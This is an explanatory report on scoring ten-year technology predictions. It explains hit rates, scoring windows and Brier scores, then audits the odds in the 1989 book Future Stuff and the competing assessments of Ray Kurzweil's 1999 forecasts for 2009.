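# How accurate were ten-year technology predictions in popular writing?

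## What counts as a ten-year forecast and how to score one

A ten-year technology forecast is a published claim about technology at a stated date roughly eight to twelve years ahead. Specialists write such forecasts for governments and companies, and journalists, futurists, columnists and users of web forums write them for general readers. Popular forecasts have long been common in magazines, newspapers and bestselling books. Most of those published between 1989 and 2016 have now reached their dates, so anyone can check whether they came true.

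Ten-year forecasts are hard to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far it could trust long-range forecasts, reviewed past forecasting exercises and learned little. The forecasts were often too vague to judge and seldom gave odds, and there was no simple baseline to compare the results with. Popular writing has the same problems, probably more often.

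### Existence, adoption and effect

A sentence that makes several predictions is hard to score as a whole, because some may come true and others not. For example, a writer in 2010 might have written, "By 2020 you will be able to buy a driverless car, one American household in ten will own one, and road deaths will have halved."

A technology forecast can make a claim about existence, adoption or effect. An existence claim, such as "You will be able to buy a driverless car", is that somebody will have built the technology or put it on sale by the date, and one car on sale is enough to confirm it. An adoption claim, such as "One household in ten will own one", gives the share of people, homes or firms that will use the technology, and checking it requires a survey. An effect claim, such as "Road deaths will have halved", is about what the technology will do to work, health, politics or daily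 life. Checking this example requires a count of deaths and some reason to think that driverless cars, rather than better airbags, caused the fall. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" on the ground that nobody can verify them.

The gap between a technology existing and being widely adopted can be very wide. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because developers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not.

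There is some evidence that forecasters are better at predicting whether a technology will exist than at predicting its effects. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) reports on a project in which the consultancy Arb Research scored the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Asimov got 11 of 15 right on pure technology (73%) but only 23 of 52 overall (44%). The gap was smaller for Heinlein (41% against 32%) and Clarke (51% against 47%). The samples are small and the horizons are thirty years or more, so these results apply only loosely to ten-year forecasts. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes futurists as fairly good on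 what is feasible, too early on dates and poor on social consequences, but this is the author's impression and not based on a count.

### Verdicts, windows and timing errors

Five verdicts are enough for nearly every case:

- *Right*: the thing happened as the forecaster described it, within the scoring window.
- *Right but late*: it happened as described, after the window had closed.
- *Partly right*: a substantial part of the claim came true, or the figure came close.
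- *Wrong*: it has not happened, or something incompatible with it has.
- *Cannot be judged*: the wording is too loose, or the facts are out of reach.

The hit rate is the share of scored forecasts that are right. It excludes forecasts that nobody can judge. Forecasts that came true late or only in part count toward the total, but not as hits.

How a scorer treats middling cases changes the result a good deal. If a forecaster promised solar cells of 40% efficiency and the best reached 36%, Mullins would call the forecast partially realized, which seems fair. Karnofsky's percentages leave out everything that Arb marked "ambiguous or near miss". Including Asimov's 14 such cases in his total lowers his overall rate from 44% to 35%.

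The scoring window is the span of years around the predicted date within which an event still counts as a hit. A common choice, which Mullins used for several hundred expert forecasts, is 30% of the horizon on either side. A forecast made in 2000 about 2010 has a horizon of ten years, so its window extends three years each way, from 2007 to 2013. The 30% is a judgement call, as Mullins acknowledges, but some allowance is needed because hardly anyone who writes "in 2010" means to exclude January 2011.

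The timing error is the year the event happened minus the year forecast. If a product forecast for 2010 came out in 2014, the error is +4, and the forecast was right but the product was late. If it came out in 2008, the error is −2, and the forecaster was too cautious. For an adoption claim, the event year is when use first reached the stated share.

If someone wrote "by 2010" and the technology arrived in 2004, the statement was true, so the forecast should be scored as correct, with a timing error of −6 years. Mullins instead treats an event that comes before the forecast window opens as a failure. Forecasts of things that already existed should not get credit for early arrival. For example, a 1964 study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

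An average timing error makes forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out predicted events that never happened. It therefore means little without the hit rate. For example, someone who made ten forecasts, two of which came true a year late and eight of which never came true, has an average timing error of +1 year.

### Calibration and the Brier score

When a forecaster gives odds, a scorer can do better than count hits. The usual measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In its usual modern form, the score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Brier's own version also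 added the squared error for the event *not* happening, so it ran from 0 to 2.)

Suppose an imaginary forecaster made five forecasts in 2000 about the world of 2010:

| Forecast for 2010 | Stated odds | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with cameras are on sale | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Most American adults use the internet | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Workers dictate most office documents | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
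| Electronic books outsell printed ones | 40% | No | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| Driverless taxis carry paying passengers | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.74, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.148. About two thirds of the total comes from the dictation forecast, which was confident but wrong.

Our forecaster's 0.148 comfortably beats two simple baselines. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. Someone who knew only that two of the five would happen, and said 40% each time, would score 0.24. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls this kind of base-rate result the score to beat. If our forecaster had given no odds and simply said yes to the first three and no to the last two, the score would have been 0.20, from one miss in five. That is worse than 0.148, although the opinions are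 the same.

The scoring rule, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If you believe something is 70% likely and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you claim certainty instead, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

Calibration, a related but separate measure, is how closely the stated odds match how often the events happened. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), about 70% of forecasts made at 70% should come true. Brier checked calibration with 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The five forecasts in the table above are far too few for such a check, since each has different odds.

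Well-calibrated forecasts can also be nearly useless. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the forecaster's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Most popular forecasts don't state probabilities, so neither measure can be applied to them. Open Philanthropy points out that a writer who is right half the time looks well calibrated if the stated confidence was 50%, but badly overconfident if it was 90%. One could read every unqualified "will" as 100% confidence, but the Brier score would then equal the share of misses, which adds nothing to the hit rate. Most popular writing therefore has to be scored by hit rate.

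### How a hit rate misleads

The most common problem is vague wording. Open Philanthropy collected a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone with the statistics can score. It also collected a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

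A scorer can fix the meanings of vague words in advance. Mullins read "soon" as one to five years, "several" as four to ten and "significant" growth as more than 15%, and did not count statements with "may" or "could" as forecasts. This makes the scoring consistent, though the original writer may have meant something else. If the scorer instead discards forecasts that are too vague to judge, a writer who turns vague whenever the outcome is uncertain will lose few points for it, and the forecasts that remain will be the safer ones.

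Splitting one forecast into several is harder to spot. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer scorer for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. The prediction is a miss if counted as one forecast but has a 50% hit rate if counted as two, and the only hit is the claim that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

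Splitting a forecast into separate claims can also lower a forecaster's score. If three claims depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, one mistake is counted four times. One reader of Armstrong's results gave the extreme example of a thousand forecasts of computer performance, one for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, which would almost certainly all be right or all be wrong. Dividing a forecast into existence, adoption and effect also splits it, so hit rates are best compared within each kind of claim. Otherwise, the invented driverless-car sentence would earn a third of a point if a single car went on sale.

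Easy forecasts raise a writer's hit rate. Suppose a writer makes ten bold forecasts and gets two right, a rate of 20%. If the writer adds ten forecasts as easy as Open Philanthropy's example, that world population will still exceed five billion in ten years, and all ten come true, the rate rises to 60%. Arb tried to account for this by grading difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On predictions graded 4 or 5, Heinlein's hit rate fell from 32% to 6%, or one right out of 17, while Clarke's rose from 47% to 58%. The gap between them was therefore 52 percentage points on the harder predictions, compared with 15 overall. However, the grades are opinions formed decades later, when it is hard to remember that something obvious now was once surprising.

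Selective memory can also distort judgements of accuracy. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about whether forecasting works rely on famous hits or famous misses, depending on the side. Asimov's 1964 forecast of a telephone with a screen for documents and photographs is a popular example. Gizmodo observes that a generous reader will see Skype in it, while a sceptic will recall the dozens of videophone predictions from the 1950s and 1960s and the actual research at Bell Labs. Scorers can avoid this bias by choosing the forecasters or the document before looking at the results, and then scoring every forecast. Karnofsky picked the three writers because they were famous for their fiction, and Arb scored only their non-fiction.

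### The chance level, and who keeps score

Chance alone would give a score of 50% only if each question had two equally likely answers, or if the guesser picked at random between two listed answers. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's political forecasting tournaments, every question came with a complete list of answers, so a random guesser had a known chance of being right, either one half or one third. A magazine writer has no such list and picks one future out of an enormous number. Most of the specific things someone could have predicted about 2010 did not happen.

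Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed by assuming that every forecast event happens at some point in a 59-year span, with each year equally likely. A ten-year forecast with a 30% window covers seven of those years (the target year and three on each side), so a random guess would succeed 7/59 of the time, or about 12%. With a 50% window, the figure is 11/59, or about 19%. Across all the horizons in the study, a random guess would succeed 21% of the time with the 30% window.

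Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the study, did not find this convincing, and there are two reasons for doubt. The 59 years come from the study's own data (the longest forecast plus the largest timing error), and the model assumes that every prediction eventually comes true, though some, such as flying cars, may never do so. Still, the arithmetic shows that a 30% hit rate can be well above chance.

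Beating chance takes little skill, though, because any adult knows enough to rule out most random futures. It would be more useful to compare forecasts with what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or with a straight-line extrapolation of the existing trend. Such baselines seldom survive from the year of the forecast, and without one we can't tell whether a hit rate of 40% is impressive or poor.

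The score also depends on who does the scoring. Kurzweil claimed that 102 of 108 forecasts he made in 1999 for 2009 were right, while two groups of volunteers rated 42% and 30% of his forecasts for that year at least weakly true. Forecasters know what they meant and interpret their own words generously. Outsiders may be stricter, or may mark a correct forecast wrong because they don't know that a product exists.

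Even disinterested scorers can disagree about a plain sentence. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, so the forecast looks right if Heinlein meant only that people would reach space, but it was wrong if he meant the kind of travel people buy tickets for. A verdict is therefore worth little unless the scorer publishes the original wording and their interpretation of it, so that others can challenge the verdict. Arb did this, and offered readers five dollars for every cell of its spreadsheet they persuaded it to change.

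## A 1989 book that gave odds, dates and prices for 275 products

*Future Stuff*, a 1989 paperback by Malcolm Abrams and Harriet Bernstein, is a rare popular forecast with stated odds. It describes about 275 consumer products, from a flat television to a $15,000 electronic book, that the authors expected in American shops by 2000. Nearly every entry lists percentage odds and a year, and most list a price.

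In May 2007 Leonard Richardson found a copy of the book in a used bookshop. From June 2007 to March 2008, he looked up a product a day, along with its patents, its press coverage and the later careers of the people behind it. In *The Future*, Richardson (2007) calls the predictions "more or less wrong", but also reports that almost all of the technologies exist in some form. A prediction could be wrong even if the technology now exists, because it was for a particular product by a particular year, usually from a particular company.

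### What the odds meant

The book's percentages are not quite probabilities. Richardson, in *TVs, Videos, Cameras*, quotes the book's definition of 100% as meaning that the product "exists in a form that can be marketed and sold", so a product could get 100% and never be sold. Lower percentages are just an interested party's estimate, according to Richardson in *Health*. A Japanese chewing gum that changed colour with the chewer's stress got 50%, although its maker had no plans to sell it in the United States. A self-cleaning house also got 50%, although it was a one-off prototype and its inventor was only giving tours of it. Richardson, in *And Still to Come*, could not work out who had arrived at that figure or how.

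Still, readers will take "Odds 90%" to mean nine chances in ten, so it is fair to score the odds as probabilities.

Many of the products were easy to predict. *Future Stuff* was published on 1 October 1989, according to Goodreads, so a forecast for 1990 was about a year ahead. Some products, such as a model railway in a briefcase, were already on sale before the book came out.

### Fifty-seven entries, scored

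The following count is this report's own, not Richardson's. It covers every entry dated 1994 or later in fifteen of the audit's 27 parts (1–3, 5–9, 13, 17–20, 26 and 27), or 57 entries out of 166. Of these, 23 are dated 1997 or later and are ten-year forecasts in the strict sense. The rest looked five to seven years ahead. The count omits one further entry, on telephone cards, because the audit misprints its year as 1004.

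An entry counts as a hit if the product it described was available to American buyers, including hospitals and companies, by the stated year plus 30% of the horizon. A web page that does the same job as a promised gadget doesn't count. Two entries were about adoption, that four-wheel steering would be as common as front-wheel drive and that smart cards would replace most magnetic-stripe cards. Both failed on adoption, so they count as misses. Twelve entries are unclear, nearly always because Richardson found the product on the market but didn't say when it arrived.

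| Stated odds | On sale in time | Unclear | Not on sale in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | breast scanner without X-rays, voice-activated typewriter | electronic bandage, supermarket self-checkout, electronic promotions, self-improvement chamber, video telephone, grocery smart card | four-wheel steering, high-definition TV, smart cards, visual smart cards, smart house, drive-by-wire, flat TV |
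| 70–85% | deodorant underwear, smart pill bottle, Guerrilla Information Network, memory-card camera, living skin equivalent, electric car, satellite navigation | urine-testing toilet, solar roofing, Idea Salon, rear-view TV monitor | suntan in a bottle, virtual world, personal betting machine, light-sensitive car windows, diagrammatic knitting instructions |
| 50–65% | hand-scanning lock | none | two-cycle engine, driver personality key, collision avoidance, self-cleaning house, flying saucer, stress gum, walking TV, flying car, call-screening telephone, two-receiver phone, round refrigerator, tamper-proof packaging, poison ivy vaccine |
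| 5–40% | dome home, night-vision display | multifuel vehicle, anti-noise controls | freezing and reviving humans, non-contact pen, home vital-signs monitor, plastic engine, turbine engine, weather cube, films by phone line, holograph phone |

The next table compares the book's odds with the results. The last column shows how much the hit rate would change if the unclear cases were all misses or all hits.

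| Stated odds | Entries | Average odds | Hits | Misses | Hit rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 15 | 95% | 2 | 7 | 22% | 13–53% |
| 70–85% | 16 | 78% | 7 | 5 | 58% | 44–69% |
| 50–65% | 14 | 52% | 1 | 13 | 7% | 7% |
| 5–40% | 12 | 25% | 2 | 8 | 20% | 17–33% |
| All | 57 | 65% | 12 | 33 | 27% | 21–42% |

On average, the book gave these products about a two-in-three chance of arriving on time, and roughly one in four did. The 23 strict ten-year forecasts did about as well, with five of the 20 clear cases coming true against average odds of 53%.

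The Brier score for the 45 clear cases is 0.33. It falls to 0.28 if all the unclear cases count as hits and rises to 0.40 if they all count as misses. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every product a 50% chance. The unusual definition of 100% explains only part of this, since the score is still 0.30 without the entries at 100%.

Of the long shots, 20% succeeded, close to the stated odds of 25%. The odds were less accurate for products rated more likely. Eleven products were given odds of exactly 50%, and only one of them, the hand-scanning lock, succeeded. The authors seem to have written 50% when they had no idea. Publishers Weekly complained that the sequel, *More Future Stuff*, greeted every new product in the same "gee-whiz tone", and the percentages are somewhat uniform too.

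These figures are rough because each band has only nine to fourteen clear cases. Changing two verdicts can move a rate by 20 points, and some verdicts are arguable. Three of the twelve hits (the electric car, satellite navigation and the night-vision display) count only because of the allowance for lateness. Two of the misses were good forecasts apart from their dates. Richardson found the book's descriptions of high-definition and flat televisions accurate, but the book gave 1994 for both. High-definition televisions went on sale in 1998 and flat ones in the late 1990s.

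Prices are harder to check, because the audit has a usable later price for only six of the 57. Satellite navigation and high-definition television came within 25% of their forecast prices after adjusting for inflation. High-definition televisions started at $5,000 in 1998, which was 23% above the forecast in real terms. A hand-scanning lock cost about three times its forecast, and flexible solar roofing was over 40% above the top of its range. Rear-view cameras and dictation software cost a small fraction of their forecast prices. But the prices for these last four products are from 2007, so a further twelve years of falling electronics prices explain much of the gap for the cameras and software.

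### Three entries in full

**The electric car** had odds of 70%, a date of 1997 and a price of $20,000. Abrams and Bernstein expected Volkswagen to make it, as a "so-called hybrid vehicle", and thought it depended on a breakthrough in room-temperature superconductors. Richardson reports that General Motors brought out the battery-powered EV1 in 1996, Toyota launched the hybrid Prius in Japan in 1997, and Honda launched the hybrid Insight in 1999. Volkswagen was still working on a hybrid in 2008. Nobody had developed the superconductor by then, but the earlier cars didn't need it.

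Richardson calls this "at least a partial hit". If it is read as a prediction that hybrids would exist, it is right, with a timing error of zero in Japan and +2 years in the United States, where the window runs a little over two years past 1997. It adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score. A stricter scorer could object that the entry is headed "Electric Car" and praises electric cars for producing no carbon monoxide, whereas a Prius burns petrol. The EV1 did run on batteries alone, but General Motors leased it to drivers rather than selling it. The audit has no launch prices, so the $20,000 price is not scored.

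**Satellite navigation** is the clearest success. The book predicted a screen in the car that would show the driver's position, give directions and warn of traffic jams and bad weather. The odds were again 70%, and the price was $2,500. Smithsonian magazine's *Maps of the Future* gives the predicted year as 1998. Richardson's table has 1990, which must be a slip, because the entry itself says satellites will replace an earlier kind of navigator by the end of the decade.

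Smithsonian magazine found that in 2000 a simple portable receiver cost $699 and the best models, which gave driving directions, cost $2,799. Adjusted for inflation, the book's forecast of $2,500 was about $3,470 in 2000, or 24% more than the best models cost. Counting from that year, the timing error is at most +2 years, within a window of nearly three years. The authors wrongly thought that the Global Positioning System belonged to Nissan and that satellites would send the driver a live picture of the road. Richardson, in *Future Cars*, guesses that they had spoken to a publicist and not an engineer, since a GPS satellite is only a beacon with a clock. Richardson also argues that car navigation became practical because of cheap storage for the maps, which the book told its readers to forget about.

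**Customised music cassettes** had odds of 95%, a date of 1990 and a price of 50 cents to $1.25 a song. The entry is too short-range for the sample, but it shows that claims about a product's existence, adoption and effect can have different outcomes. The book was right that a shop would copy any songs the customer chose onto a tape. A company called Personics put copying kiosks into Tower Records stores. But Richardson, in *Rent-A-Cat & Other Essential Services*, reports that few people wanted the tapes, partly because licensing problems limited the choice of songs, and Personics went bankrupt in 1991. The book also claimed that the idea would revolutionise the way people buy recorded music. Buying by the song did so about fifteen years later, through Apple's iTunes store.

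### How the products failed

Richardson had expected the predictions to be wrong, but not in so many different ways. Many of the products were made, but hardly anyone bought them. Toshiba made a 3-D camcorder, as forecast, but it was a commercial failure and the company built only 500. According to Richardson's *Get Smart*, the maker of a pen-operated computer built about 4,000, shipped 2,000 and destroyed the rest. Counting such products as hits because they were on sale makes the book look more accurate than it was, as the two hits in the top band of the table show. The company behind the breast scanner sold eighteen units, and the buyers of eight asked for their money back, some complaining that it flagged too many women as high-risk. The voice-activated typewriter was on sale, but Richardson writes in *Look! No Hands!* that speech recognition remained "pretty lame" for about fifteen years.

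Other inventions found buyers the book had not predicted. An ornithologist designed binoculars worn like spectacles for birdwatchers and opera-goers, but they became an aid for people with macular degeneration, who have lost their central vision. A bottle cap that records when a patient takes a pill has been used only in medical trials. An electrical device that reduces sweating did not replace deodorant, but according to Richardson's *Looking Good, Feeling Good*, it helps people who sweat heavily and amputees whose stumps sweat.

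Some of the ideas made money, but not for the person or company named in the book. Richardson's main example is the impotence pill, which made someone else a fortune. Toyota's success with the hybrid is a similar case. A forecast that names the winning company is much riskier than one that names only the product, but the book gave a single figure for both.

Some products succeeded in a simpler form than the book predicted. It predicted phone cards and supermarket loyalty cards with chips that would store the customer's balance or points. Both kinds of card became common, but they store little more than a number, and a company's computer holds the balance or points. Richardson, in *Phone Stuff*, calls the phone-card entry "amazingly accurate" apart from the chip.

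Phones and the internet replaced the last group. Free web pages took the place of the weather cube, a $100 gadget that showed the forecast on a small screen. Much the same happened to the hand-held betting terminal, the sports-score pager and the wristwatch pager, though the company behind the sports pager was still selling it in 2007, apparently to gamblers.

### No entry for the mobile phone

*Future Stuff* has no entry for the mobile phone or the internet, though Richardson slightly overstates the omission in writing on the front page that the book seems not to mention either at all. In *For Those who Have Everything*, Richardson came across a cellular phone inside a solar-powered briefcase, and a second one appears in the last chapter as a feature of an imagined tablet computer. The book also describes Prodigy, an early online service, almost entirely as a shop, whereas Richardson remembers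 it as a place where people went to talk to each other. The closest thing to the web in the book is the Guerrilla Information Network, a free, decentralised news service to which anyone could contribute, which was given 80% odds for 1999.

Richardson argues in *Good Stuff in Small Packages* that the 1989 book left out mobile phones because of its format. The book listed new products, and the mobile phone already existed, though it was big and clumsy. A watch with a pager in it was new, so it got an entry, with odds of 95%. The watch failed because mobile phones became smaller and cheaper. The format also treated each invention as a separate machine, often with its own network and bill. Richardson points out in *Stuff You Wouldn't Believe!* that nobody in the book seems to have expected all these services to run on one common platform.

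The omission doesn't directly lower the book's hit rate, which covers only the forecasts it made. A reader who wanted to know what would change daily life by 2000 would have missed the two most important answers, and a Brier score wouldn't reflect that either. The omission does lower the hit rate indirectly, because the same oversight made several gadget forecasts wrong, but the effect in the sample is small. If the weather cube and the betting machine counted as hits because people could do the same things online, the total would rise from 12 to 14.

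The book's reliance on interviews probably did more harm to the odds. The main source for each product was the person trying to sell it, and Richardson notes that such people tend to be too optimistic about when they will finish and how well the public will receive the product. The book gave Paul Moller's flying car odds of 100% for 1991, at a price of $100,000. In 2007 Moller was hoping for certification by the end of 2008, at a price of $500,000 or more. Interviews also let one enthusiast influence several forecasts. Jerome Svigals, who had written a book called *Smart Cards*, appears in at least three entries about smart cards, with odds between 95% and 100%.

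Yet Richardson thinks *Future Stuff* is much more accurate than most books of predictions, partly for the same reason. Abrams and Bernstein mostly talked to small companies with something specific to sell, and avoided the grand visions of large corporations and the future of society. An inventor with a prototype knows whether the product can be built, but is a poor judge of whether strangers will pay for it. Abrams and Bernstein had nobody else to ask, because the products had no customers yet.

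## Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009

Abrams and Bernstein collected their forecasts from inventors, whereas Ray Kurzweil, himself an inventor, based his largely on graphs. He is known for a scanner that could read any typeface and a machine that reads aloud to blind people. His 1999 bestseller *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The forecasts for 2009 cover topics including laptops, schools, warfare and the stock market. Kurzweil wrote them in the present tense and did not assign them probabilities.

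*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book as one of its five case studies. Scorers' estimates of the share of its 2009 forecasts that came true range from 30% to 94%. A stricter scorer, using a different list of Kurzweil's forecasts, arrived at 7%.

### From a curve to a forecast

The forecasts rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2010) writes in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that the performance a dollar buys in any information technology grows exponentially, even through wars and recessions. He argues that progress accelerates because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to replace it leads to another kind, and the exponential trend continues. Kurzweil doesn't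 apply the law to products like razors, and he accepts that it can't predict which company or technical standard will win.

Kurzweil estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every year. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, which matches his description of 2009 electronics as about a thousand times more capable than 1999 electronics at the same price. With a doubling time of eighteen months, the ten-year increase would be only about 100-fold, and with two years it would be 32-fold. Kurzweil also believes that the doubling time itself shrinks over time, which he calls doubly exponential growth.

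Two of the 2009 forecasts follow almost directly from the curve. One was that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. Kurzweil marks it correct because a $500 graphics card could reach 0.9 trillion at its peak. The software engineer Dan Luu, who scored several futurists' predictions in 2022, declined to judge it because he considered peak speed a poor measure of what a computer can do.

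The other forecast was that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion calculations per second), Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of the human brain. IBM's Roadrunner, in operation by 2009, reached a little over one. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, since IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine that would start running in 2012. Both were describing the same miss, because supercomputer speeds were growing so fast that a forecast could be too high by a factor of nearly twenty and still be only three years early. Three years is just inside the usual 30% window for a ten-year forecast, so this one should count as a hit.

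Most of the other forecasts don't follow from a curve in this way, because they are about adoption. A graph of calculations per dollar doesn't show whether people will want to dictate their letters or wear a computer as an earring. These adoption forecasts cause most of the disagreement between scorers.

### Scores from 94% to 7%

Kurzweil has graded his 2009 forecasts twice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, breaks down the first assessment, from early 2010. Of 108 predictions, Kurzweil called 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" (meaning that they would come true within a few years), three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. By October he had divided the same material into 147 predictions, of which he called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The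 share he rated entirely or essentially correct fell from 94% to 86%, mainly because the finer division produced many more partially correct forecasts.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided the text more finely, into 172 statements. He first judged ten of them, chosen at random, and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. Nine volunteers then rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Users of Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good deeds, separately assessed the same list.

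| Scorer | Forecasts scored | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | the same list | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | 59, for several dates | 7% | 93% |

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's ratings and the volunteers'. Armstrong told the volunteers to give the forecasts until 2011 to come true, and Kurzweil put only 12 of the 147 in the nearly-on-time category. Without those 12, he would still rate 78% as correct, compared with the volunteers' 42%, so they disagree mostly about forecasts that he considers entirely correct. Armstrong's instructions probably account for some of the disagreement. He told the volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt where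 the wording was ambiguous, though he also told them not to mark a forecast down for being obvious.

Luu's 7% comes from four correct forecasts out of 59, or seven of 62 if some arguable cases count. It is hardly comparable with the other figures because Luu used a Wikipedia list that mixes forecasts from several of Kurzweil's books, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and only about fifteen of them are for 2009. Luu also read the forecasts strictly. For example, Luu rejected the forecast that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones had arrived.

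Luu also objects that Armstrong's 42% is a share of all ratings, not of forecasts, so a volunteer who rated everything had far more influence than one who rated ten statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports nearly the same result when each volunteer counts equally. A more serious weakness is that the nine volunteers produced only about three ratings per statement, too few to judge any particular one reliably.

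### The same forecasts under different scorers

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves, a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole and a travel jacket with 18 hidden pockets for gadgets. The shoe is a fair example, but carrying a phone in a jacket pocket does not embed a computer in the jacket. Kurzweil made a similar forecast for 2019, that computers would be inside furniture, jewelry, walls and clothing, and Luu judged it wrong even for that later date.

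Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, all on one network. He calls this essentially correct. He counts nearly a dozen for someone at a desk, including the printer, and expects multi-core processors to bring the total above twelve because he counts each core as a computer. IEEE Spectrum questions whether many people carry a dozen, and whether many of their devices connect to each other, apart from a phone and its earpiece.

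A reader of Armstrong's results objected that a multi-core processor is still one computer, and also found Kurzweil's use of "common" and "typical" odd. The reader would call a technology common if nobody is surprised to see it, and typical if people are surprised when it is missing. Kurzweil seems to call a technology common when it is merely on sale, and typical when nobody would be surprised to see it. If he reads his own book this way, many of his predictions that a technology would be widely used become predictions only that it would exist.

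Kurzweil's forecast that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" can be checked against market figures. He marks it correct, arguing that most image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices already used stacked layers. IEEE Spectrum calls 3D chips a niche product and cites a 2008 survey that projected they would have about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In his own review, Kurzweil quotes a 6% projection for 2015 for one important type of stacking. Chips with such modest prospects for 2015 seem unlikely to have been common in 2009.

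Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by dictation. He rates the forecast partially correct because a dictation app became popular on the iPhone in December 2009, though he concedes that most text was not dictated. Since the forecast was specifically about most text, it was wrong. Luu describes machine transcription as still very poor in 2010. Kurzweil had developed and sold speech recognition systems, and may have shared the optimism that Richardson noticed in the inventors behind *Future Stuff*.

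The forecast of displays built into eyeglasses is easier to defend. Kurzweil wrote only that such displays "are also used", and by 2009 the US Army had some and Japanese companies were making others for consumers. Luu still marks the forecast wrong, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999 and a few specialised users don't show foresight. The forecast is correct if it means only that some people would use such displays, but Luu is right that it would then deserve little credit.

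Kurzweil was the stricter judge of his forecast that cars would drive themselves on intelligent roads. Armstrong's list split the forecast in two, but Kurzweil treated it as one and marked it wrong, "about ten years off". That estimate was also too optimistic. Luu lists pervasive self-driving cars among the changes that Kurzweil wrongly expected by 2010 and again by 2019.

### Kurzweil's defence

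Kurzweil mainly accuses his critics of selection bias. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong, and Kurzweil replied that those seven were no basis for judging the rest of the 108. His objection was fair and applies to much of the criticism of futurists, but not to Armstrong, who included every statement.

He also argues that critics don't know what is already on the market. He says nobody could buy a telephone that translated speech in June 2009, but several popular apps did this by December. Some of Armstrong's volunteers probably overlooked products like these. But the disputes over the jacket and the multi-core processor are about what words mean, so better knowledge of the market wouldn't settle them.

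Kurzweil interprets his predictions strictly in some cases and loosely in others. He defends the one about eyeglass displays by pointing out that he never said most people would use them, but he says "personal computers" should include music players, cameras and phones. IEEE Spectrum finds it hard to reconcile his objection to "myopic" interpretations with defences that depend on exact wording.

Its stronger argument concerns a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, the forecast came true, but it described something that was already happening. BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, and people in the audience may already have owned such devices.

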